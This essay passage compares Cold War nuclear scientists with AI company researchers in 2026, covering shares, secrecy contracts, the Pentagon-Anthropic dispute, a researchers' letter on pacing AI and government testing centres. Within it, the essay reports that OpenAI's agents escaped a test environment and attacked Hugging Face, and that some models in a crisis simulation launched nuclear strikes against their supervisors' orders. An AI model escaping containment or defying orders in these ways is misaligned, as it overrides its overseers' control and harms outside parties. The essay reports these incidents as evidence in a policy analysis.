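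Evangelista also found that foreign scientists and activists became freer but less effective after Soviet politics opened up in 1989. One large exception was a proposal by the American physicist Thomas Neff. In October 1991 he approached Viktor Mikhailov, a senior Soviet weapons official, in the corridor at a meeting and suggested that the United States buy uranium from dismantled warheads to fuel power stations. The idea appealed to Mikhailov because his laboratories badly needed money. The United States and Russia agreed to the deal in 1993, and it ran for twenty years.

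### Dissent, loyalty and Velikhov's two roles

Sakharov suffered far more for his dissent than any American scientist in this history. Oppenheimer lost his clearance but kept his job, his home and his freedom to travel, while Sakharov lost seven years of freedom and much of his health. Yet dissent won him far more trust from other scientists and the public than any loyal scientist gained. In 1989 electors from the Academy of Sciences chose him for one of its reserved seats in the new Soviet legislature, and respondents to a poll taken shortly after his death that December ranked him the most revered person in Soviet history.

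Because Velikhov was loyal to the government, he could travel, advise Gorbachev and arrange experiments that Sakharov could never have organised. In return, he had to use his reputation to support the government. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’* describes a press conference where he and Sagdeev, alongside a Kremlin adviser and a general, promised countermeasures to SDI. His committee published doubts that SDI could stop missiles, but its 1984 report also devoted a chapter to the danger of space weapons attacking the ground, a main theme of Soviet diplomacy.

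The Americans who worked with Velikhov were also useful to the Soviet government. Velikhov twice chose von Hippel to present a conference's conclusions to Gorbachev. Von Hippel suspects that his title, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, made him sound like the head of all American science, and that Gorbachev wanted such a person on Pravda's front page to win over hardliners.

Velikhov was therefore a scientist with his own judgement and an envoy of the state. His secret commission reached a conclusion the arms industry did not want, and he took a real risk by bringing the seismologists in before the Politburo had agreed. But he took that risk to support a moratorium Gorbachev already favoured, and none of these episodes shows him publicly opposing a policy of the leader he served. He was most independent in his private advice to officials and in what he allowed other people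 to do. He was the chief sponsor of the forum at which Sakharov spoke, and he later invited Sakharov onto the board of an international foundation. Through that role Sakharov met Gorbachev in January 1988, and he used the meeting to hand over a list of political prisoners.

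## How AI company researchers differ from Cold War government scientists

Velikhov and Sakharov worked for a state that owned every laboratory in the country, and most of the American scientists in this history built weapons for a government that owned the results. The most capable general AI models come from private frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their researchers differ from Cold War scientists in six ways. The table gives the expected effect of each difference on its own.

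| Difference | Influence | Co-optation | Credibility cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company owns the technology | Higher over the product, lower over government policy | Higher | Higher |
| Staff hold shares | Little change | Higher | Higher |
| Contracts enforce secrecy | Higher | Higher if shares depend on silence, otherwise lower | Higher for those who stay silent |
| The company holds the decisive facts | Higher | Higher | Higher |
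| Staff can easily leave | Higher | Lower towards one company, not towards the industry | Lower for those who leave the industry |
| The state buys and regulates | Higher for executives, little change for staff | Lower towards the state | Higher among officials |

### Ownership and shares

The columnist Peggy Noonan thinks ownership makes the atomic bomb project and AI development "polar opposites". In her October 2026 Wall Street Journal column, republished in Mint as *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, she argues that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and then controlled the technology. She says private companies started, paid for and carried out the work on AI without oversight from any representative of the public.

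Because AI companies are privately owned, their executives can delay a model without asking any official. Oppenheimer had no such power over the hydrogen bomb, since his committee could only ask Truman not to build it. Senior researchers whom an executive trusts share some of the executive's power, but most researchers have to persuade a superior, who answers to investors.

Officials also have more reason to doubt what these researchers tell them. *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), the Arabic version of a Financial Times column by the historian Adam Tooze, describes the main figures in AI as businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. Tooze writes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and called for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of spreading alarm to get rules that would protect their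 market position.

Shares give ordinary staff a similar interest. JASON paid its members by the day, and they had university salaries to live on. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

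A researcher who holds shares in an AI company has a personal stake in what officials say and do about it. An Anthropic researcher with 10,000 shares, for example, would have held $971,700 at one day's closing price of $97.17. By the next morning the price had fallen to about $87.63, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and the holding would have lost about $95,400. That same day a senior Pentagon official said on television that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain. The price was already falling, so his remarks may have had nothing to do with the drop.

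It is harder to say which policies the shares would lead a researcher to favour. Costly safety rules reduce profits, but they may also keep out smaller rivals and prevent a disaster that could ruin the whole industry. A critic can therefore find a selfish motive for almost any position the researcher takes. Shares can also make a researcher more independent, since someone who has sold enough of them can afford to resign.

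### Secrecy by contract

A Cold War scientist who revealed nuclear secrets could go to prison. An AI researcher who reveals a company's plans has usually only broken a contract, although stealing trade secrets is a crime. The lighter penalty should make it easier for AI researchers to warn the public.

A contract can restrict some speech that secrecy law does not, because a non-disparagement term forbids a person to criticise the company even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to accept such a term for life, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's earned shares, and it released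 most former staff from the term.

The AEC's 1950 order against discussing even unclassified facts about the hydrogen bomb was similarly broad. But a physicist who defied it risked losing their security clearance, while Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his savings. A former employee who accepts such a term also loses credibility if the term becomes known, because nobody can tell whether their silence means approval.

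California has since limited what these contracts can do. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate, but the act does not protect them if they go to a newspaper. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

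An AI safety researcher in California has a clearer right than Cold War advisers had to warn the authorities of a danger that breaks no law. Congress gave those advisers no comparable channel. Garwin could testify against the supersonic airliner because committees invited him and he avoided discussing his confidential report. The California researcher's warning will only be effective, however, if the authorities have the staff and knowledge to act on it.

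Some AI researchers face both kinds of secrecy. Adevărul reports that the American military used Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified systems. Anyone who works on such a system normally needs a clearance as well as a contract.

### Who holds the decisive facts

During the Cold War, the government held secret information about weapons, but outsiders could work out much from published physics. Ashton Carter calculated how long a laser would take to destroy a missile with a formula that any physicist could check. Outsiders have no comparable formula for predicting what a new AI model will do. They can test a model once the company gives them access, but they usually cannot see its training data, the company's full internal tests or the versions it has not released.

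Officials also depend on what the companies tell them. Noonan writes that nobody at a high level of government has shown a full or timely understanding of the companies' work. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), the former deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman had already argued that governments could no longer hope to monopolise control of the technology.

Officials who want to understand a model have few people to ask besides AI company researchers, which should increase those researchers' influence. This reliance also increases the risk of co-optation, since researchers generally need their employer's permission to publish internal results. A company can mislead the public just by choosing which accurate findings to release. Researchers who quit can speak more freely, but they lose access to new results and their knowledge soon goes out of date.

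### Ease of leaving

Cold War physicists could leave weapons work too. York moved from the Pentagon to a university, and Bethe kept his post at Cornell throughout. But a physicist who wanted to keep designing American warheads had only two main laboratories to choose from, and the AEC paid for both.

AI companies compete hard for the same researchers, and California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Managers who expect researchers to leave have good reason to listen to them, which gives researchers more influence over their employers than most weapons designers had.

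Moving to a rival does less to protect a researcher's judgement, because the new employer also pays in shares and wants to release better models. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, hoping to put more emphasis on safety, and Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Teller similarly helped create a second weapons laboratory after leaving Los Alamos, although he wanted faster work on the hydrogen bomb.

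Universities offer researchers more freedom to speak than AI companies do but much less computing power, and government pays far less than the companies. Federal officials are generally barred from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a researcher who joins the government may have to sell shares first. Giving up the shares should make the researcher's advice easier to trust.

### The state as customer

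No physicist at Los Alamos could set conditions on how the Army used the bomb, but Anthropic tried to set them for the military's use of Claude. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for every lawful purpose.

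Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from a later court opinion:

- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.
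- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

According to a Fortune story relayed by SoylentNews, the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require businesses to accept government contracts.

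Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged him in two courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that he had unlawfully punished the company for its public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority also held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

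According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

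Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

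The dispute shows that a company can refuse the state, but it is weak evidence that a company can influence military policy. The military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, and it can buy models from other companies. Nothing on record shows that the military gave up any use of AI because of the dispute. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business.

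Anthropic's refusal of the contract term is better evidence against co-optation by the government. The company could refuse partly because it had other customers. The contract was worth about 0.25% of what Anthropic later raised on Nasdaq, while the AEC's laboratories depended on the government for almost all their money. But a company with this independence can also be more dependent on investors.

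The company's warnings about AI also made some officials and their allies trust it less. In *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, Foretek (2026) reports that a think tank aligned with President Trump urged the court in November to reject the rehearing and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Nichols similarly used Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb against him. But Oppenheimer alone lost his clearance, while the exclusion affects work by everyone at Anthropic, including researchers who may have disagreed with its terms.

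The government may also be gaining some control over who can use new models. Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted*, an opinion blog post hostile to both men, says that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to about twenty government-approved organisations, under a nominally voluntary executive order. If this account is right, owning a model no longer guarantees that a company can choose its customers.

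### Private interests in the Cold War

Private companies were more involved in the nuclear scientists' world than Noonan's contrast assumes. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed so the money would keep coming. AT&T, the telephone company, ran the Sandia weapons laboratory for the government for more than forty years. Garwin worked for IBM, and Wilson has found evidence that Bethe consulted for weapons makers while he was a public critic.

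People making the comparison also tend to mix up two kinds of job. Most members of PSAC and JASON were part-time advisers with secure posts elsewhere, and their closest counterpart today is a university computer scientist on a government panel. An AI company researcher has more in common with Roy Woodruff, who wanted to correct Teller's claims about the X-ray laser but worked at Livermore for a director who would not let him. Woodruff's career and his laboratory's budget gave him strong reasons to keep quiet, and AI researchers who hold shares in their company have a further reason that he did not.

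An AI company researcher's main conflict of interest is easy to see. People who hear an OpenAI employee testify can take the salary into account, though not the size of the employee's shareholding. Cold War scientists' consulting work often stayed hidden, and Matias, drawing on Wilson, writes that even conflict-of-interest policies ended up protecting the network of experts from accountability. A hidden interest can do more damage than a known one when it is revealed, as in the dispute over Bethe and Garwin more than fifty years after their article.

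Matias also applies this suspicion to independent researchers, including himself. He argues that people outside the industry should have stable jobs evaluating AI and admits that this is partly an argument about money.

### Whether the analogy needs close similarity

These differences are a problem for anyone who wants to copy nuclear policy, but people also use the comparison in other ways. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies and kept those that dealt mainly with AI risks or governance and made recommendations. The works fell into four groups: early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

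Her central finding is that several uses of the analogy do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. Writers can adapt concepts from nuclear strategy. One proposal turns mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Writers can also draw warnings from nuclear history. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for instance, suggests that countries will reject an agreement that preserves a rival's lead. Because governments once seriously discussed putting atomic energy under international ownership, people can propose something equally ambitious for AI without sounding absurd.

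This is a good answer to critics who only list differences. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, for example, objects that AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. Hatz can reply that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. But her method favoured works by people who already thought the comparison was worth making, so her review is better evidence of how those people use the comparison than of whether their lessons are right.

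Predictions about AI researchers based on earlier scientists require some similarity between the two cases. For example, expecting AI researchers to have little influence because Roosevelt rejected Bohr's proposal and the Army held back Szilard's petition assumes that government still makes the main decisions. Only Hatz's first group of studies discusses scientists as political actors in much detail.

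Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, compares AI executives with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Both make decisions that could harm millions of people, but voters elect the president, and Congress can impeach him. AI executives have no such mandate, and she notes that they keep control over releases even when employees call for regulation or publicly resign.

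Her second comparison concerns what the Pentagon calls surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Governments guard warheads and try to prevent any unauthorised use, while AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. As an example of poor control, she describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. She concludes that companies cannot regulate themselves and that the government needs time to act. Her article fits Hatz's finding well, because the differences are what make the nuclear case useful to her. (In discussing the Pentagon dispute, she mentions that courts found the department's action unlawful but not that an appeals court had upheld one of the designations four days earlier.)

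Noonan's argument is also about who should be in control, but she oversimplifies the history. The US government did pay for the bomb and own it, but Szilard and other scientists had to urge it to begin, and Briggs filed away the British report that showed a bomb was feasible. The government also did not understand "the exact nature of the science", as Noonan claims it did, since Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. She is right that AI companies can continue without a government order, and this difference matters most for researchers' influence.

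Ownership matters less in explaining why people build something they fear. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the physicists' reasons for building it and found that many resemble the reasons AI developers give now. He expects some of the same pressures to lead companies to build a superintelligent AI if it proves possible, though he warns that history does not repeat itself exactly.

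## AI researchers' policy efforts compared with the nuclear cases

Many people who build AI fear what they are making, as the physicists did, and in 2026 they tried to influence government in five main ways. They signed a collective letter, took government jobs, advised officials directly, reviewed an accident at a company as outsiders, and resigned with a public warning. These efforts drew enormous attention, but it is hard to name a government decision that any of them changed.

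| Effort | Main request | Closest nuclear case | Government decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Prepare ways to slow AI research if necessary | Szilard's petition of 1945 | None known |
| Posts in government testing centres | Take test results into account | PSAC | Little in the United States, unclear in Britain |
| Company heads' talks with officials | Slow down together as models improve | The laboratory directors' meeting with Carter | Possibly a voluntary accord |
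| Outside reports on the Hugging Face incident | Let independent experts check what happened | The Physical Society's 1987 study | None known |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation | End the race between companies | Rotblat's departure in 1944 | None known |

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A letter signed by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies came out on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signers wrote that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing this work.

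Both senior and junior people signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Nearly a quarter of the first signers (267) stayed anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have feared for their jobs, although the list doesn't include their reasons.

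The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this was why so many could sign, since they did not have to agree on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. This also meant a government could nominally meet the request by paying for research on pacing without ever slowing anything. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, supported the letter but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

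OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI employees therefore had less trouble delivering their message than Szilard did in 1945, when General Groves held back his petition for a week. But OpenAI's part in the drafting makes the letter a poorer guide to what its employees wanted. In its endorsement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said pacing might become necessary "at some point in the future", and the letter requires nothing of OpenAI in the meantime.

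The White House does not seem to have answered the letter directly, but it did respond in September, when Amodei made a stronger appeal and wrote that the industry needed to slow down. President Trump called the campaign a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside* reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science council, PCAST, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. His co-chair, Michael Kratsios, said much the same on Fox News, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

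Sacks and Kratsios were right that any company can stop its own work without permission, but the signers had already explained why that would not be enough. Axios compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Telling each company to follow its conscience does not change those incentives, but shared, verifiable rules would, and the signers wanted help developing the tools for them.

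The government did take two steps toward what the letter asked for. Kratsios said that talks with China about avoiding shared risks were essential, and the two governments announced an AI dialogue later in September. Trump also asked PCAST for a report on AI risks, although both its chairmen had just dismissed the companies' appeal. Nothing on record connects either step to the letter, and the attack on Hugging Face in July had given officials a separate reason to act.

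### Researchers in government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests new models for dangerous abilities. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as their developers intend. But neither AI companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

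In the summer of 2026 the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of use for several weeks. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on that model's capabilities. Transformer found that these tests had little effect on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the President, including the White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, several business leaders and Sacks.

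CAISI's position resembles that of PSAC under Johnson and Nixon, when capable scientists gave advice that nobody had to follow. Unlike Herbert York at the Pentagon, CAISI's researchers cannot order a project to stop.

Their jobs have also been insecure. *How AI safety is dying in government* (Axios, 2025) reported that supporters of the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, were already trying to prevent staff cuts in February 2025. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Accounts differ on whether he lost his job entirely. The Associated Press says the government fired him, but Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) withdrew an earlier statement that he would leave the centre.

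Nixon's White House had similarly rejected Franklin Long for the National Science Foundation because of his views on missile defence. Burns, by contrast, seems to have suffered for his former employer's reputation. If so, other researchers have reason to think a job at an AI company could later disqualify them from public service.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. The Associated Press says he resigned, while Khanna (2026), a letter from a Democratic congressman to the Commerce Department, cites reports that the White House forced him out. In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre had not resumed them by November. A lawsuit like the one over the Garwin report could be harder to win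 here, because the law on government records exempts companies' trade secrets.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November officials had asked the centre's staff to report there informally. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story, says critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the centre could gain prominence and money. Moving into the White House helped PSAC in 1957, but Eisenhower wanted its advice. Trump's advisers had already played down the danger the centre exists to measure.

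Britain's AI Security Institute has done better than CAISI, its American counterpart. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the institute's, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in 2026, they published lists of weaknesses that included several found by the institute and none found by CAISI. This is the clearest sign that researchers in government affected what companies did or disclosed, although publishing a weakness is a smaller step than delaying a release, and the institute, like CAISI, cannot order a company to do anything.

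Fellowships give researchers another way to take part in policymaking. In *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists announced that it had chosen its new AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants. They will draft proposals on subjects such as how the government should test models before using them. The fellowship gives them no decision-making power, but the federation's founders also had none when they learned how Congress worked and helped defeat the May–Johnson bill.

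### Company heads as advisers

On 29 July, the day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters that he and White House officials had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". Two months later the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, met Trump and signed a one-page accord promising internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. The accord is voluntary, and Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

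Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, the laboratory directors who lobbied Carter against a test ban, had the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Altman and Amodei had a harder task because they were asking for a slower pace from an administration that wanted a faster one.

The accord is the best candidate for a decision that AI experts changed. Two weeks before the meeting, Trump was attacking the campaign to slow AI down, and then he endorsed outside audits. But Sacks had said all along that the companies should make their own products safe, and the accord mostly leaves them to do so. It does not limit how fast they develop new models. Trump may therefore have given the companies' leaders a ceremony and some useful promises without changing his policy.

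### Outside reviews and embedded evaluators

On 26 August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood studies how to keep them under control. OpenAI held the records of its agents' activity, so the groups needed its cooperation to see them.

A company that gives outside reviewers access to its records can require the right to edit their report in return. It may have a good reason, such as removing details of a security flaw it has not yet fixed, but it could also use that right to delete an embarrassing finding. The American Physical Society had to negotiate over deletions from its 1987 study even though it paid for the study itself. Readers can better judge such a report if they know which records the reviewers saw, who chose those records and who could delete passages.

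Sacks attacked METR's independence, calling the group "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The Tribune's account of his post includes no evidence for this. Such ties would matter a good deal in a review of Anthropic, but they are less of a problem in a review of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Any bias would have made METR too harsh on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that a reviewer will be too lenient.

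The reports did not cause OpenAI's first response to the incident. By the end of July, Altman had already said that the attack had forced the company to pause its own training. METR and Redwood may have influenced what OpenAI did afterwards, but we would need to know what it had planned before it saw their findings to show this.

In September Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An inside evaluator could notice a problem before an accident, while METR and Redwood could only investigate afterwards. But a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation. JASON survived its 2019 contract dispute because it had another paying client and supporters in Congress. Evaluators with no legal right of access would need similar protection, especially after an unwelcome report. An outside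 auditor that depends on one company's fees is similarly vulnerable.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on the first and most expensive stage of training AI models. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and wrote that people in the industry sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He urged researchers to demand better conditions, and suggested that companies might have to agree on a pace or temporarily stop improving some abilities, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports.

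Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Rotblat had to keep his reasons for leaving secret, but Coxon's colleagues could answer him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). That admission may be more informative than the resignation, since Hubinger still worked there and had more to lose by making it.

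Coxon had less evidence of wrongdoing than the headlines suggested. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that the pressure to win would eventually make companies cut corners, a reasonable prediction that outsiders can also make. Roy Woodruff, by contrast, had specific technical facts about the X-ray laser that contradicted what Teller was telling officials.

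Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei appealed for a slower pace only days after Coxon's posts, but he gave the Hugging Face attack as his reason. Rotblat had most of his influence later, through the Pugwash conferences, so it is too soon to say what Coxon's departure will achieve.

### A proposal that AI researchers lead on arms control

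The conference paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also uses Pugwash as one of its models. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Energy Department laboratory, want other researchers to invent ways to verify limits on military AI.

Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, they used neutron patterns to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can show in advance whether an AI model will make a crisis worse. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes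 against their supervisors' orders. Two countries could therefore sign an agreement in good faith and still be unable to predict how their own systems would behave.

Fujimoto and Benz propose research on whether limits on computing power would reduce the risks from military AI, and on tamper-resistant equipment to check that countries comply with those limits. They suggest that each country should want its adversary to keep humans in control, since an automated opponent could be more dangerous than a hostile officer. They admit that the timing may be wrong for formal agreements, and that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal inspection system after decades of talks. Private companies, widespread skills and civilian uses made biology hard to inspect, and software is probably even harder to inspect.

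The closest nuclear precedent is the experts' work at Geneva in 1958 on detecting nuclear tests, and AI researchers could do the same kind of technical work. They have a weaker claim to lead on strategy, where Wohlstetter's complaint about physicists also applies to them. Fujimoto and Benz partly accept this, since they tell AI researchers to study deterrence and work with diplomats. But the two rely on the success of past arms control more confidently than the evidence of scientists' role in it allows, because much of the credit given to Pugwash comes from its own participants.

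### The charge of self-interest

Critics say that AI companies warn about their technology out of self-interest. Some argue that talk of catastrophe advertises the products by making them seem all-powerful. Sacks accused the companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel".

Coxon made a good case that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He also said that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. An advertising campaign would require the opposite, but outsiders can't check his claim.

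This reply does not clear the people who signed the July letter while they held shares. Nor does the fact that they came from rival companies, since cartels are formed by rivals. A better reply is that the signers asked for tools that governments could use across the whole industry, whereas a cartel needs only a private agreement. Such tools could still favour large companies over small ones, so the signers' motives remain mixed, and their warnings have to be judged on the evidence. The Hugging Face attack is better support for those warnings than any statement of sincerity, since OpenAI had no obvious wish to publicise that its agents had broken into another company.

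### Attention and decisions

The attack also makes it hard to measure what the researchers achieved. It frightened both officials and researchers, so a new policy that came after a warning may have been a response to the attack. The Federation of American Scientists mentions a bipartisan bill in Congress that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. Its sponsors could have had the same idea without any letter or resignation.

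Attention may still influence policy later. Pauling's 1957 petition, with 11,000 signatures, did not stop nuclear testing, but it helped keep fallout in the public mind until the 1963 treaty. If the US government starts funding tools to pace AI development, the July letter will be an obvious explanation, because it called for exactly that. Its signers would have to share the credit with Anthropic, which had publicly called in June, seven weeks before the letter, for a coordinated way to pause AI development.
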